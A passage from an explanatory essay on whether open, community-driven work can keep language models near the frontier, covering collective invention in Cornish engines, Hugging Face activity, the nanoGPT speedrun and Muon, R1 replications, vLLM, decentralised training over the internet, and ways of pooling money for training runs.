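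The patent expired in 1800, so anyone could copy and change the design. For about a decade there was very little progress. Mine owners were glad to stop paying Watt and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly report on every engine's design, operation and duty. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine that he chose not to patent, and others took up the design. William Pole, an engineer who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, estimated that average duty had risen from 28 million to over 50 million since 1821, and the best from 47 million to more than 100 million. He found it hard to say who had made most of the improvements, because there were so many and each was so small.

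The economist Robert Allen had already named this pattern "collective invention". He found it among the ironmakers of Cleveland, in northern England, who told their competitors how their blast furnaces were built and how well they worked. Nuvolari gives several reasons why it took hold in Cornwall. Theory couldn't yet predict how an engine would perform, so comparing real ones was the best guide. Investors usually held shares in several mines and gained when the whole district improved. Engineers worked from job to job, and a good published performance figure won them the next one. People also remembered Watt's patent, and from 1750 to 1852 Cornish engineers took out only 14 of Britain's 873 steam-engine patents, although Cornwall had the country's liveliest engineering community.

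In the decade before 1811, Cornish engineers were free to copy and modify Watt's design, much as people can now copy a model's weights, but they made little progress until they started comparing results in public reports. Trevithick's engine arrived at almost the same time as the reports, though, so the improvement can't be credited to the reports alone. When mining declined after the 1850s, average duty slowly fell even though the reports continued until 1904, because improvement also depended on mines continuing to invest in engines.

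### Conditions the precedents share

In each of these projects, contributors could make a change without redoing everyone else's work, easily check whether it had helped, and share it with others. Language model development meets these conditions only in part.

| | Wikipedia | Stockfish | Cornish engines | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a change | A reader's judgement | Thousands of games against the old version | Water raised per bushel of coal | Benchmarks, which cover part of what users want |
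| Smallest useful change | One corrected word | A few lines of code | A new valve or a higher steam pressure | A training example, or a whole fine-tuned copy |
| Cost of a trial | A few seconds of work | Hours of donated processor time | Small, since the mine needed an engine anyway | A few dollars for a small fine-tune, vastly more for frontier pretraining |
| What returns improvements | Everyone edits one text | Copyleft and one shared version | Monthly reports and a custom of not patenting | Usually only the contributor's goodwill |

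Language models come closest to meeting the testing condition. Anyone can run a benchmark on a downloaded model, often for very little money. But Stockfish's score measures what its users want, which is an engine that wins more games, while a language model can gain on a benchmark just by learning its style of question or by imitating the model that does the grading, as Vicuna probably did. The comparison with Fishtest is much closer where a program can check the answer, as with computer code that must pass a set of tests.

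The cost of trials varies much more. One way round it may be to learn from machines that people are already running, as happened in Cornwall. Thousands of firms now run open-weight models, and each has some idea of where its model fails, but nothing like Cornwall's monthly report collects what they know. The owner of a closed model has a similar source of information, because every customer's request passes through its servers, and it needn't share what it learns with competitors.

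Permissive licences don't require anyone to share their improvements, and shared improvements would be hard to merge. Stockfish avoided the merging problem by having whole networks compete for a single place. A community could do the same with fine-tuned copies of a language model if its members agreed on what counts as winning and could afford to train a challenger.

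## What outside contributors have done with released models

People outside the leading labs have been modifying released language models since early 2023, long enough to test the premise that their improvements get merged. Thousands of them have improved a copy of someone else's model, but it is much harder to find an improvement that others built on and that ended up in one of the best open-weight models.

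### The fine-tuning wave of 2023

Alpaca was one of the fine-tuned LLaMA models that alarmed Sernau. To make it, the Stanford team prompted one of OpenAI's models with 175 example tasks written by people and had it generate about 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on the generated examples.

Alpaca's training ran on data-centre chips. Eric Wang got it onto a consumer graphics card with LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft had published in 2021, and the saving was mostly in memory. Ordinary training holds four numbers for every weight it adjusts: the weight, the direction in which it should move, and two running averages that Adam, the usual optimiser, uses to decide how far. At four bytes each, 7 billion weights need 112 gigabytes, and the largest consumer cards had 24. Wang left the original weights fixed and trained thin matrices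 of rank 8 beside two of the big matrices in each of LLaMA's 32 layers:

32 layers × 2 matrices × (2 × 4,096 × 8) = 4,194,304 trained numbers

That is about 0.06% of the model. Training it takes 67 megabytes of memory on top of the fixed weights, which fit in 14 gigabytes or less. The finished update is small enough to email, so people could swap updates freely.

Running a model also became easier. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor. It stores most weights in about four bits instead of sixteen. It groups the weights into blocks of 32, stores one scaling factor per block, and rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. This shrank the smallest LLaMA from about 14 gigabytes to about 4 and made its answers only slightly worse.

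When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, people set aside the earlier fine-tuned models and started again from the new one. Contrary to Sernau's expectation, the earlier updates never accumulated into one steadily improving LLaMA. Some hobbyists blended models by averaging their weights, and for a time in early 2024 these blends held many of the top places on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Hugging Face replaced that leaderboard in June 2024, partly because some models seemed to have been trained on the test questions.

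LoRA and llama.cpp remained in use longer than the models that made them famous. Developers built laptop apps on llama.cpp. LoRA was just as useful to companies that keep their models private. In 2024, for example, Apple used LoRA updates to adapt the small model on its phones to different tasks.

### Learning to sound like ChatGPT

Many of the 2023 models had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and their makers reported that they had nearly caught up with it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

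About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. Surprised by how good the models looked, the team ran standard tests of academic knowledge, factual recall and programming. The imitators trained on broad conversation did no better on these tests than their base models, and sometimes did worse, and training on more imitation data hardly helped.

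The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, ChatGPT and the best imitation model both gave an overview, a tidy list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker with no training in the subject, or no time to check, could easily miss the errors.

Imitation did work on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 Wikipedia-style factual questions with answers, and a LLaMA model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. Imitation models built on larger base models also did steadily better. They concluded that the open community should build better base models, since a small set of conversations could hardly make up for what ChatGPT had learned from perhaps a thousand times as much text.

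Outsiders now have much better base models to start from, because companies publish them. They have also found that some abilities transfer well. The Stanford reasoning model that Zemlin praised is an example, since correct answers to mathematics problems are hard to fake with a confident style. Its success is consistent with the Berkeley result, because the project combined a narrow target with a strong base model, the conditions under which imitation had worked in 2023.

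Copying may be getting less useful, though. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who works on the fully open OLMo models, thinks the best open developers still train on answers from the strongest closed models. He thinks this matters less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model now learns more from its own attempts than from another model's answers. If he is right, outsiders are gaining less from the cheapest method available to them, and reinforcement learning needs far more computing power.

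### What happens to a model on Hugging Face

Each model on Hugging Face has a discussion page where anyone can comment or propose a change through a pull request. Choksi and colleagues collected all activity on these pages between May 2022 and December 2024. The data covered 1,122,334 models from 247,838 authors. Only 94,997 of the models, or 8.5%, had any comments or pull requests.

Even those had little activity. On average, the first and last contributions were 43 days apart, and about two people contributed over a model's whole life, each making about 1.6 comments or pull requests. Interest peaked when a model came out, fell sharply within about 50 days and then stayed low, often at zero. Popular models also lost activity. Among models with at least ten contributors, activity declined more consistently in larger groups, whereas popular software projects usually last longer.

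Most proposed changes were to documentation. Choksi and colleagues argue that outsiders can do little else to a finished set of weights, and that developers would rather use their computing power to train a new model than to repair an old one. The comments were often requests for help. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on the page for OpenAI's speech model Whisper, mostly answering technical questions. The main exception was Geneformer, a gene-activity model, where outsiders contributed technical improvements and the maintainer responded to them.

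People stayed interested in open models but moved to newer ones. Choksi and colleagues followed users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own computers, and found a burst of discussion around each new release and almost none around the previous one. They found similar patterns among people who use models for art, finance and role-playing, and compare this movement to a software community splitting off from its project every 50 days. Across the whole site, the last three months of the study had nearly nine times as many comments as the first three, and fifteen times as many new models.

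The study is less informative about contributions made elsewhere. A programmer who makes a model run faster will usually send the change to GitHub, and a researcher who finds a better training method writes a paper. The volunteer group EleutherAI does much of its work on the chat service Discord. Companies that fine-tune a model for their own use may tell nobody. People who fine-tune a model also normally upload the result as a new model rather than submit a pull request to the original. Some of those million uploads must be improvements that a count of comments would miss.

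But separate uploads improve later models only if somebody merges them or starts from the best one, and most seem to go unnoticed. The Open Source Initiative cites Hugging Face data in which about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads. This concentration would help if improvements flowed back into those 200 models, as they do in Stockfish, where everyone works on the same engine. Judging by the models' discussion pages, though, contributors mostly send back documentation fixes and complaints.

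### The nanoGPT speedrun

Contributors have built on each other's work much more successfully where they share training code and an agreed test. The clearest case is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, set it up in 2024 using code that descends from nanoGPT, a compact training program by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. The contest's page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), sets these rules:

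1. Entrants train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its average loss is 3.28 or lower on a fixed sample of about 10 million tokens of web text.
2. They can't change the stream of text that the model trains on or the text that tests it.
3. They must submit enough runs to show, at a 1% significance level, that the average run reaches the target.
4. They can't use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but add up to half an hour of preparation.

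Everything else is allowed. A loss of 3.28 matches Karpathy's own reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. Since the loss is −ln(p), it corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about one in 27. Karpathy's reproduction took 45 minutes in May 2024. The record fell to 12 minutes by mid-October and to under three by the end of January 2025.

Each entrant in the NanoGPT speedrun starts from the code that holds the record and submits a change, so gains accumulate as they do in Linux or Stockfish. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Most gains are tiny, much as they were in the development of Cornish steam engines. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from one stretch of 2025, each saving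 between half a second and four seconds.

METR also sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library produced a 6.7-fold speedup, ideas adapted substantially from earlier work produced another 3.0-fold, and ideas that originated in the contest produced 1.6-fold. The most successful single import, which was largely a switch to a new PyTorch feature, cut the time by 30%. The contestants were therefore very good at finding published ideas and making them work together, but had fewer of their own at first. Original ideas became more common once the contestants had caught up with the research literature, accounting for a third of the records after January 2025, compared with one of the first twenty.

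After interviewing two frequent contributors, METR (2026) estimated in July that a 1% speedup takes roughly 16 hours of labour. At that rate, cutting the time from 204 seconds in early January 2025 to 86 seconds in March 2026 took about 1,400 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. The estimate is very rough and probably misses many failed attempts. Still, it suggests that a small, well-organised group can do a lot with a good test, and that a closed lab could match the group's labour by hiring one or two people.

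The latest record came in October 2026, when *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a bigger proportional gain than all the other records since January 2025 combined. The computers' ordinary processors had been mostly idle during training, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text, showing which tokens tended to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much to rely on them. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that appear only a few times in the table, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2. Most of the gain came from more mundane text, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

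This is clever, but it may not help anyone build a better large model. The table covers about fifty times as much text as the network trained on in the early-2025 record. Looking up a phrase lowers the loss without the network learning much more. A frontier model already trains on trillions of tokens. Jordan acknowledged early on that some of the contest's tricks probably wouldn't scale up.

Others have scaled reasonably well to moderate sizes. Jordan trained a model twelve times larger with the October 2024 recipe, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233 of computing, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also found similar gains at the two sizes, slightly larger for the small model, and estimated that efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year. In January 2026 Karpathy said that many improvements to nanochat, his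 low-cost recipe for training a small chatbot, had come from the speedrun. Willison (2026) quotes him putting the cost of matching GPT-2 at about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, though cheaper chips account for part of the drop. Kimi K3 has over 20,000 times as many weights as the model in the main speedrun, so even these results come from models far smaller than those at the frontier.

AI agents now compete as well. By April 2026, four official records credited an agent alongside a person. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents that started from the March 2026 record, and found that their work was cheaper than human work only up to a budget of about $3,000 at best. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers a related contest for optimisers, reports 153 unattended runs by 18 models. Anthropic's Fable 5 got 82% of the way from the baseline to the best human result, Opus 5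 got 54%, and the open-weight Kimi K3 got 52%. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs. If agents take over this sort of research, the number of volunteers will matter less and computing power for experiments will matter more, which would favour the closed labs.

### How Muon reached Kimi K2

The speedrun's most important product is Muon, an optimiser that first appeared in the October 2024 record and helped cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An optimiser is the algorithm that updates a model's weights after each batch of text. Adam, the usual choice, sets the step for each weight separately, while Muon computes the update for a whole matrix of weights at once.

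Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V give independent directions and Σ holds their strengths. When M is the change that recent training suggests, a few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary step mostly follows them and the model learns little from the others. Muon replaces M with roughly UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes them about equally strong.

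Computing the split exactly would be too slow to do at every step, so Muon scales the matrix down and then applies this formula to every strength s, five times over:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly. It turns a strength of 0.1 into about 0.71 and a strength of 0.5 into about 0.77, so a direction that was five times stronger than another ends up only slightly stronger. According to Jordan and colleagues, a model trained with Muon learns as much as one trained with Adam from about two-thirds of the text, and Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

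Several people worked on it in public. Jeremy Bernstein, who had been studying the theory with Laker Newhouse, sent Jordan a draft paper that suggested this way of avoiding the slow calculation. Jordan had tuned the details in an earlier contest to train an image classifier in a few seconds. Other speedrun contestants improved it further within a week.

Moonshot AI then had to make Muon work on a large model, where one difficulty was the size of the steps. If a matrix has A rows and B columns, each number in UVᵀ has a typical size of 1/√max(A, B), so the steps shrink as the network grows. PyTorch's documentation describes Moonshot's solution, which multiplies each step by 0.2√max(A, B). This makes the steps about the same size as Adam's, so developers can keep the settings they tuned for Adam. In February 2025 Moonshot published its method and reported that Muon needed about half as much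 computation as Adam to reach the same loss. It trained Kimi K2, released that July, with a further modified version that kept training stable. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists Moonshot's use of the optimiser among its accomplishments, and METR adds that Z.ai's GLM-4.5 used it too.

This is the best evidence for community iteration so far. An idea from a public contest reached a trillion-weight model in about nine months, and the company that used it published its own improvements. However, the idea came from work by Jordan and the others on training code, not from changing a released model, and Moonshot released K2's weights only after paying to train them.

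Muon also gives open developers no obvious advantage. PyTorch now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's, so any lab can use either by changing a few lines of code. Closed labs rarely disclose their optimisers, so it isn't clear how many have adopted Muon. Jordan joined OpenAI a few months after Muon appeared.

### Rebuilding R1's training method

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained the model, but without the training code or data. The central step was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Within days, a group led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, used the method to teach a 3-billion-parameter model a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to test possible answers and correct itself, and training it took less than $30 of computing.

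That same month, Hugging Face launched a larger project, Open R1, to supply the missing pieces. It released training code and about 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions generated by R1. These helped other researchers a good deal, but Open R1 did not produce a model as strong as R1, which had started from a much bigger base model.

In March 2025 ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, and Tsinghua University released DAPO, an improved version of the method. The training program has the model generate several solutions to each problem, then makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. If every solution is right, or every one is wrong, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem. DAPO replaces such problems, among other changes. The team trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had used in one of its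 own experiments. It scored 50.4% on a hard school mathematics exam, against 47% for DeepSeek's version, with half as many training steps. The higher score amounts to only about one extra question out of 30, but the shorter training is a clear gain. The team published its code and data.

Researchers improved on a published method within two months. But the best improvement, DAPO, came from ByteDance, a company with plenty of computing power. By April, ByteDance had used DAPO in Seed1.5-Thinking, a model whose weights it kept private.

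### Software that runs models faster

Outside work on the software that serves models has had wider effects, because it helps every model that runs on that software. As a model writes an answer, it stores values for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Most early systems reserved enough memory for the longest answer a user might get, and wasted 60% to 80% of it because most answers are shorter. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley released vLLM, which allocates the memory in small blocks as the answer grows, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs. This cut the waste to under 4% and let a chip handle two to four times as many requests as it could with the best earlier systems.

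vLLM is open source, and people from many companies now contribute to it. Moonshot recommended it for running Kimi K2, so this work has reached leading open-weight models. It can also speed up training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of solutions. But a closed lab can run vLLM on its own machines or copy the idea into its private software. What remains particular to open models is that hosting companies compete to run the same weights cheaply, and each gains from the shared software.

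vLLM also lets outsiders avoid the difficulty of merging. It can keep one base model in memory and apply a different LoRA update to each request, so an update trained for contracts and another trained for medical notes never interfere with each other. Lambert suggests that companies building agents want something like this, with cheap specialised models for repetitive tasks, and says current open models serve them poorly. He thinks that for open models to take the lead in general ability, developers would need a fundamental advance, such as being able to merge and share expert models, or a hundredfold fall in the cost of training.

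## Whether outsiders can pool the computing power

Unless training becomes far cheaper, outsiders who want to build a leading model will need computing power as well as ideas. Artzi objects that volunteers can donate their labour, but somebody has to buy the chips and electricity, for exploration as well as for the final training run. He writes that if Chinese developers really did distil from American models, open models have been "hitchhiking" on closed labs' spending.

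### What a leading model costs

Researchers measure the scale of training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so some rivals may have used more. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

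Leading open models seem to take far less computation. The coding startup Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for around $500,000. Magic says its run used about half as much computation as GPT-3, so DeepSeek's would have needed roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations and cost about $25 million on the same chips. At the same price per operation, GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $3 billion. These crude conversions leave out staff and failed experiments, and the DeepSeek figure covers pretraining only. Still, the closed model probably used about a hundred times as much computation as the open one.

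A lab's total computing bill is even larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of this spending goes to serving customers.

Magic's efficiency offers outsiders some hope. The company later spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger, which beat every publicly available pretrained model on Magic's own tests of predicting unseen text. But its recipe combined dozens of changes that took nearly two years to work out. Magic also found that many changes that improve tiny models, like those in the nanoGPT speedrun, don't improve big ones.

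### Why an ordinary internet connection is too slow

Even if no outsider can afford a frontier run alone, thousands of them might pool their machines. The obstacle is communication. In a data centre, each chip works on a share of the current batch of text and calculates how each weight should change. The chips then average their results, update the weights and start the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that they do this several times a second over very fast cables. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, estimates that internet bandwidth is 100 to 1,000 times lower.

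Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, over typical home connections, which upload about 60 megabits a second. Sending and receiving one 32-bit number per weight would take about eight days. Training took about 235,000 updates, so with one such exchange per update, the run would last about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million weights, fewer than half as many as the largest GPT-2.

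Home computers also switch off without warning and run at different speeds, and their owners might send false results. The volunteers who test chess engines avoid most of these problems because each game is independent and its result is only a tiny amount of data.

### Many steps between exchanges

The main solution is to communicate less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training, in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which phones and other devices train a shared model without handing over their users' data. A round of DiLoCo works like this:

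1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for H ordinary steps and ends up with slightly different weights, θ_r.
3. It calculates the difference, Δ_r = θ − θ_r, which sums up everything it changed during the round.
4. It compresses this difference and sends it to the others.
5. All R sites average the differences and update the shared model, then begin again:

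θ_new = θ − α × (Δ_1 + … + Δ_R) / R

The number α sets how far the shared model moves. With α = 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. The original method also adds momentum from earlier rounds.

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that its makers trained over the internet, shows how much data this saves. The company Covenant AI ran the project, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe in detail. Each site trained for 30 steps between exchanges. An uncompressed difference, at four bytes per weight, is

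72 billion × 4 bytes = 288 gigabytes

and would take nearly six hours to upload at 110 megabits a second. To shrink it, each site split the numbers into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block. It rounded each of those to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to record its position. That is 14 bits for every 64 weights instead of 2,048, a 146-fold saving, so the upload shrank to about 2 gigabytes and two and a half minutes. The sites kept most of what they didn't send and added it to the next round's difference, so small but persistent changes eventually got through. Counting the 30 steps between exchanges as well, each site sent about 4,400 times less data than it would have by exchanging everything after every step.

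Each site also had to download the other sites' differences. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds on average after every 20 minutes of computing, and they assume that no site downloaded faster than 500 megabits a second. These figures are not quite consistent, since the 2-gigabyte upload alone should take longer than 70 seconds at 110 megabits a second. The sites probably had faster connections or sent some of the data while computing.

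The method loses some quality because the sites drift apart between exchanges and averaging discards part of what each one learned. Epoch AI notes that in the original DiLoCo experiments, sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss. Adding sites is more of a problem, since going from one site to eight wastes about as much as cutting the computing power by a third. If each further eightfold increase does the same, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to reach the same quality. The drift is a milder version of the trouble with merging fine-tuned models, because the sites return to shared weights every round and never get very far apart.

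### The largest runs so far

The table lists the main pretraining runs over the internet and, for comparison, Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centres. Lidin and colleagues tested all four models themselves. The operation counts use a standard approximation, 6 × weights × tokens. MMLU is an exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Who could take part | Operations | MMLU |
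|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved groups | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved groups | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta's staff | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

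INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 training steps between exchanges, on up to 112 chips at 14 sites. Epoch AI finds it roughly as capable as a small Qwen model that Alibaba trained with a similar amount of computation around the same time, so training over the internet didn't waste much computation. Consilience, however, did no better than guessing on the MMLU benchmark.

Covenant-72B is a real advance on both. It roughly matched Llama 2 70B after training on about half as much text, though it did worse on some tests. After fine-tuning, it scored 64% on school mathematics problems, against 79% for K2, an open model of similar size from the LLM360 project. But Llama 2 was almost three years old when Covenant-72B came out. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic,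 so he has a stake in closed models, but Lidin and colleagues' choice of comparisons supports his view.

Anyone could join, so the organisers needed a way to catch bad contributions. Their validator program applied a site's difference to the model and checked whether the model got better at predicting a small sample of text. Each site also had its own assigned text, and if its difference helped more on random text than on its assigned text, the site had probably copied someone else's work and its score went negative. Good scores earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, about 17 at a time.

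Each site needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the participants weren't hobbyists. Pluralis has instead tried splitting a model's layers between machines so that nobody has to store the whole model. It trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way on a volunteer network.

Paying contributors can attract machines faster than relying on volunteers, but it also exposes a project to other people's interests. Covenant AI left Bittensor soon after finishing its model. According to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, the remaining participants planned a trillion-weight model, timed to coincide with US regulators' review of a fund that would hold the network's currency.

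Reinforcement learning may suit scattered machines better than pretraining, because much of the work consists of writing attempts at problems, and each attempt can be made independently. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to write solutions, which were used to further train an existing 32-billion-weight Qwen model. In this kind of training, machines can work from a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so a slow download needn't delay the others. The machines writing solutions used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional centralised setup.

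### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the frontier. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

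Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long, because the networks would run out of machines. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, has equipment worth about $30 billion, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI therefore thinks decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, but it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

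Frontier models have grown since that estimate. Training GPT-6 Astra took over 40 times as much computation as a Folding@home-sized network could supply in 100 days, and about 2,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. A network with Bitcoin's resources could still train a model using three times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra, but frontier models will pass that level around the middle of 2027 if they keep growing 4.3-fold a year. The estimate also leaves out the quality lost by averaging across many sites.

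Closed labs can use the same techniques, and they invented some of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), for example, came from Google DeepMind and Google Research. A large company might spread one run over several of its own sites because no single site has enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run might work across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger data centres first. A company with private cables between its sites will find this easier than strangers on home connections.

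### Organisations that share the bill

Pooling money avoids most of these technical problems, since a group that can pay for a data centre doesn't need to train over the internet. Some projects try to pool both money and computing power.

Project Tapestry, which LeCun helped launch, is the most ambitious attempt to pool computing power. The AI Alliance, a non-profit with more than 200 member organisations, hosts it and plans to give control to a board drawn from the largest contributors. LeCun said in June 2026 that participants had come from the EU, Britain, India, Japan and several other countries, along with IBM, Nvidia, AMD and Intel. They supply their own computers, and anyone can sign up. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes his speech, which includes a line about surpassing proprietary systems. But LeCun also said that many countries have perhaps already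 lost the race to build large language models, because these need so much computing power. He sees a better opening in the next generation of AI, which he expects to handle the physical world.

Tapestry's partners would exchange only weights, much as in DiLoCo, so a national archive or a hospital might be willing to join. But nobody else could inspect or filter a partner's training data, so the other participants would have to judge each contribution by its effects, as Covenant AI's validator did.

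Marin, the open project that began at Stanford, has got furthest. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that its first model, with 8 billion weights, was trained on chips donated by Google and beat or matched the comparable Llama model on 16 of 19 tests. The next, with 32 billion weights, used spare chips that Google could take back at any time. Hall, then the project's only full-time worker, found that one person couldn't look after a large run on borrowed machines. In 2025 Marin joined Open Athena, a non-profit that Siegel co-founded, and has since grown to ten full-time staff.

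In August 2026 Marin started training a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing power. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest training run anyone has conducted in public. The optimiser is a descendant of Muon, so some of the speedrun's work returned to an open project. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pretraining finished on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens on 768 chips. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), from a Chinese business site, puts the total at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than five times the figure for Covenant-72B and about a third of the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At Magic's prices the run would cost less than $10 million, roughly what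 Anthropic spends on computing in two hours.

Marin's team doesn't claim to be building the world's best model. Dial explains that a model meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it is the best available, but one meant only to approach the frontier is still useful if it falls a bit short. He therefore preferred a design he could trust to finish by December over riskier ideas.

*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Marin's smaller model, Snowball, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The project was short of data as well as computing power. Feuer found little good public data for reinforcement learning, and says other new labs buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams instead. Snowball was also the first Marin model to receive substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena, including Harshit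 Varma, whose fine-tuning method made it better at command-line tasks. Marin had been working in public for over a year by then, so even a very open project may take a while to attract such help.

Governments could pay for larger runs. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, want public money for every stage, including running the finished models. They cite BLOOM, which BigScience trained on a French public supercomputer, and GPT-SW3, a Swedish model developed because ChatGPT was poor at Nordic languages. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes using shared European machines to work on a much larger model, with about a trillion weights.

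Tan and colleagues acknowledge the objection that public projects are slow and that special interests can capture them. They reply that governments also produced GPS and the internet, and that CERN, the European physics laboratory, shows how countries can run an institution well together. CERN is an encouraging example of shared governance, but it doesn't have to outpace companies that multiply their spending every year. Tan and colleagues mainly want everyone to have access to good, accountable models, and publicly funded models could meet that aim without reaching the frontier.

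### Lambert's consortium

Lambert expects companies to share the cost of training open models eventually. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that training a competitive model is starting to cost billions of dollars instead of millions, while a company that gives its best model away forgoes the profit from selling it. Meta has already moved away from doing this, and he expects Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai to run into financial trouble if they don't. Meanwhile, more companies are coming to depend on open models. He thinks many of them would pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost of a frontier model to secure the supply, especially if they could influence the model's design or get early access.

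He describes Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition as an attempt to start such a group with one rich company's money, and he doubts that Nvidia will pay forever. The Nemotron models might compete too strongly with Nvidia's biggest customers, or those customers might build their own chips and cut into the profits that fund the models. Nvidia might also keep the models for itself if they became good enough.

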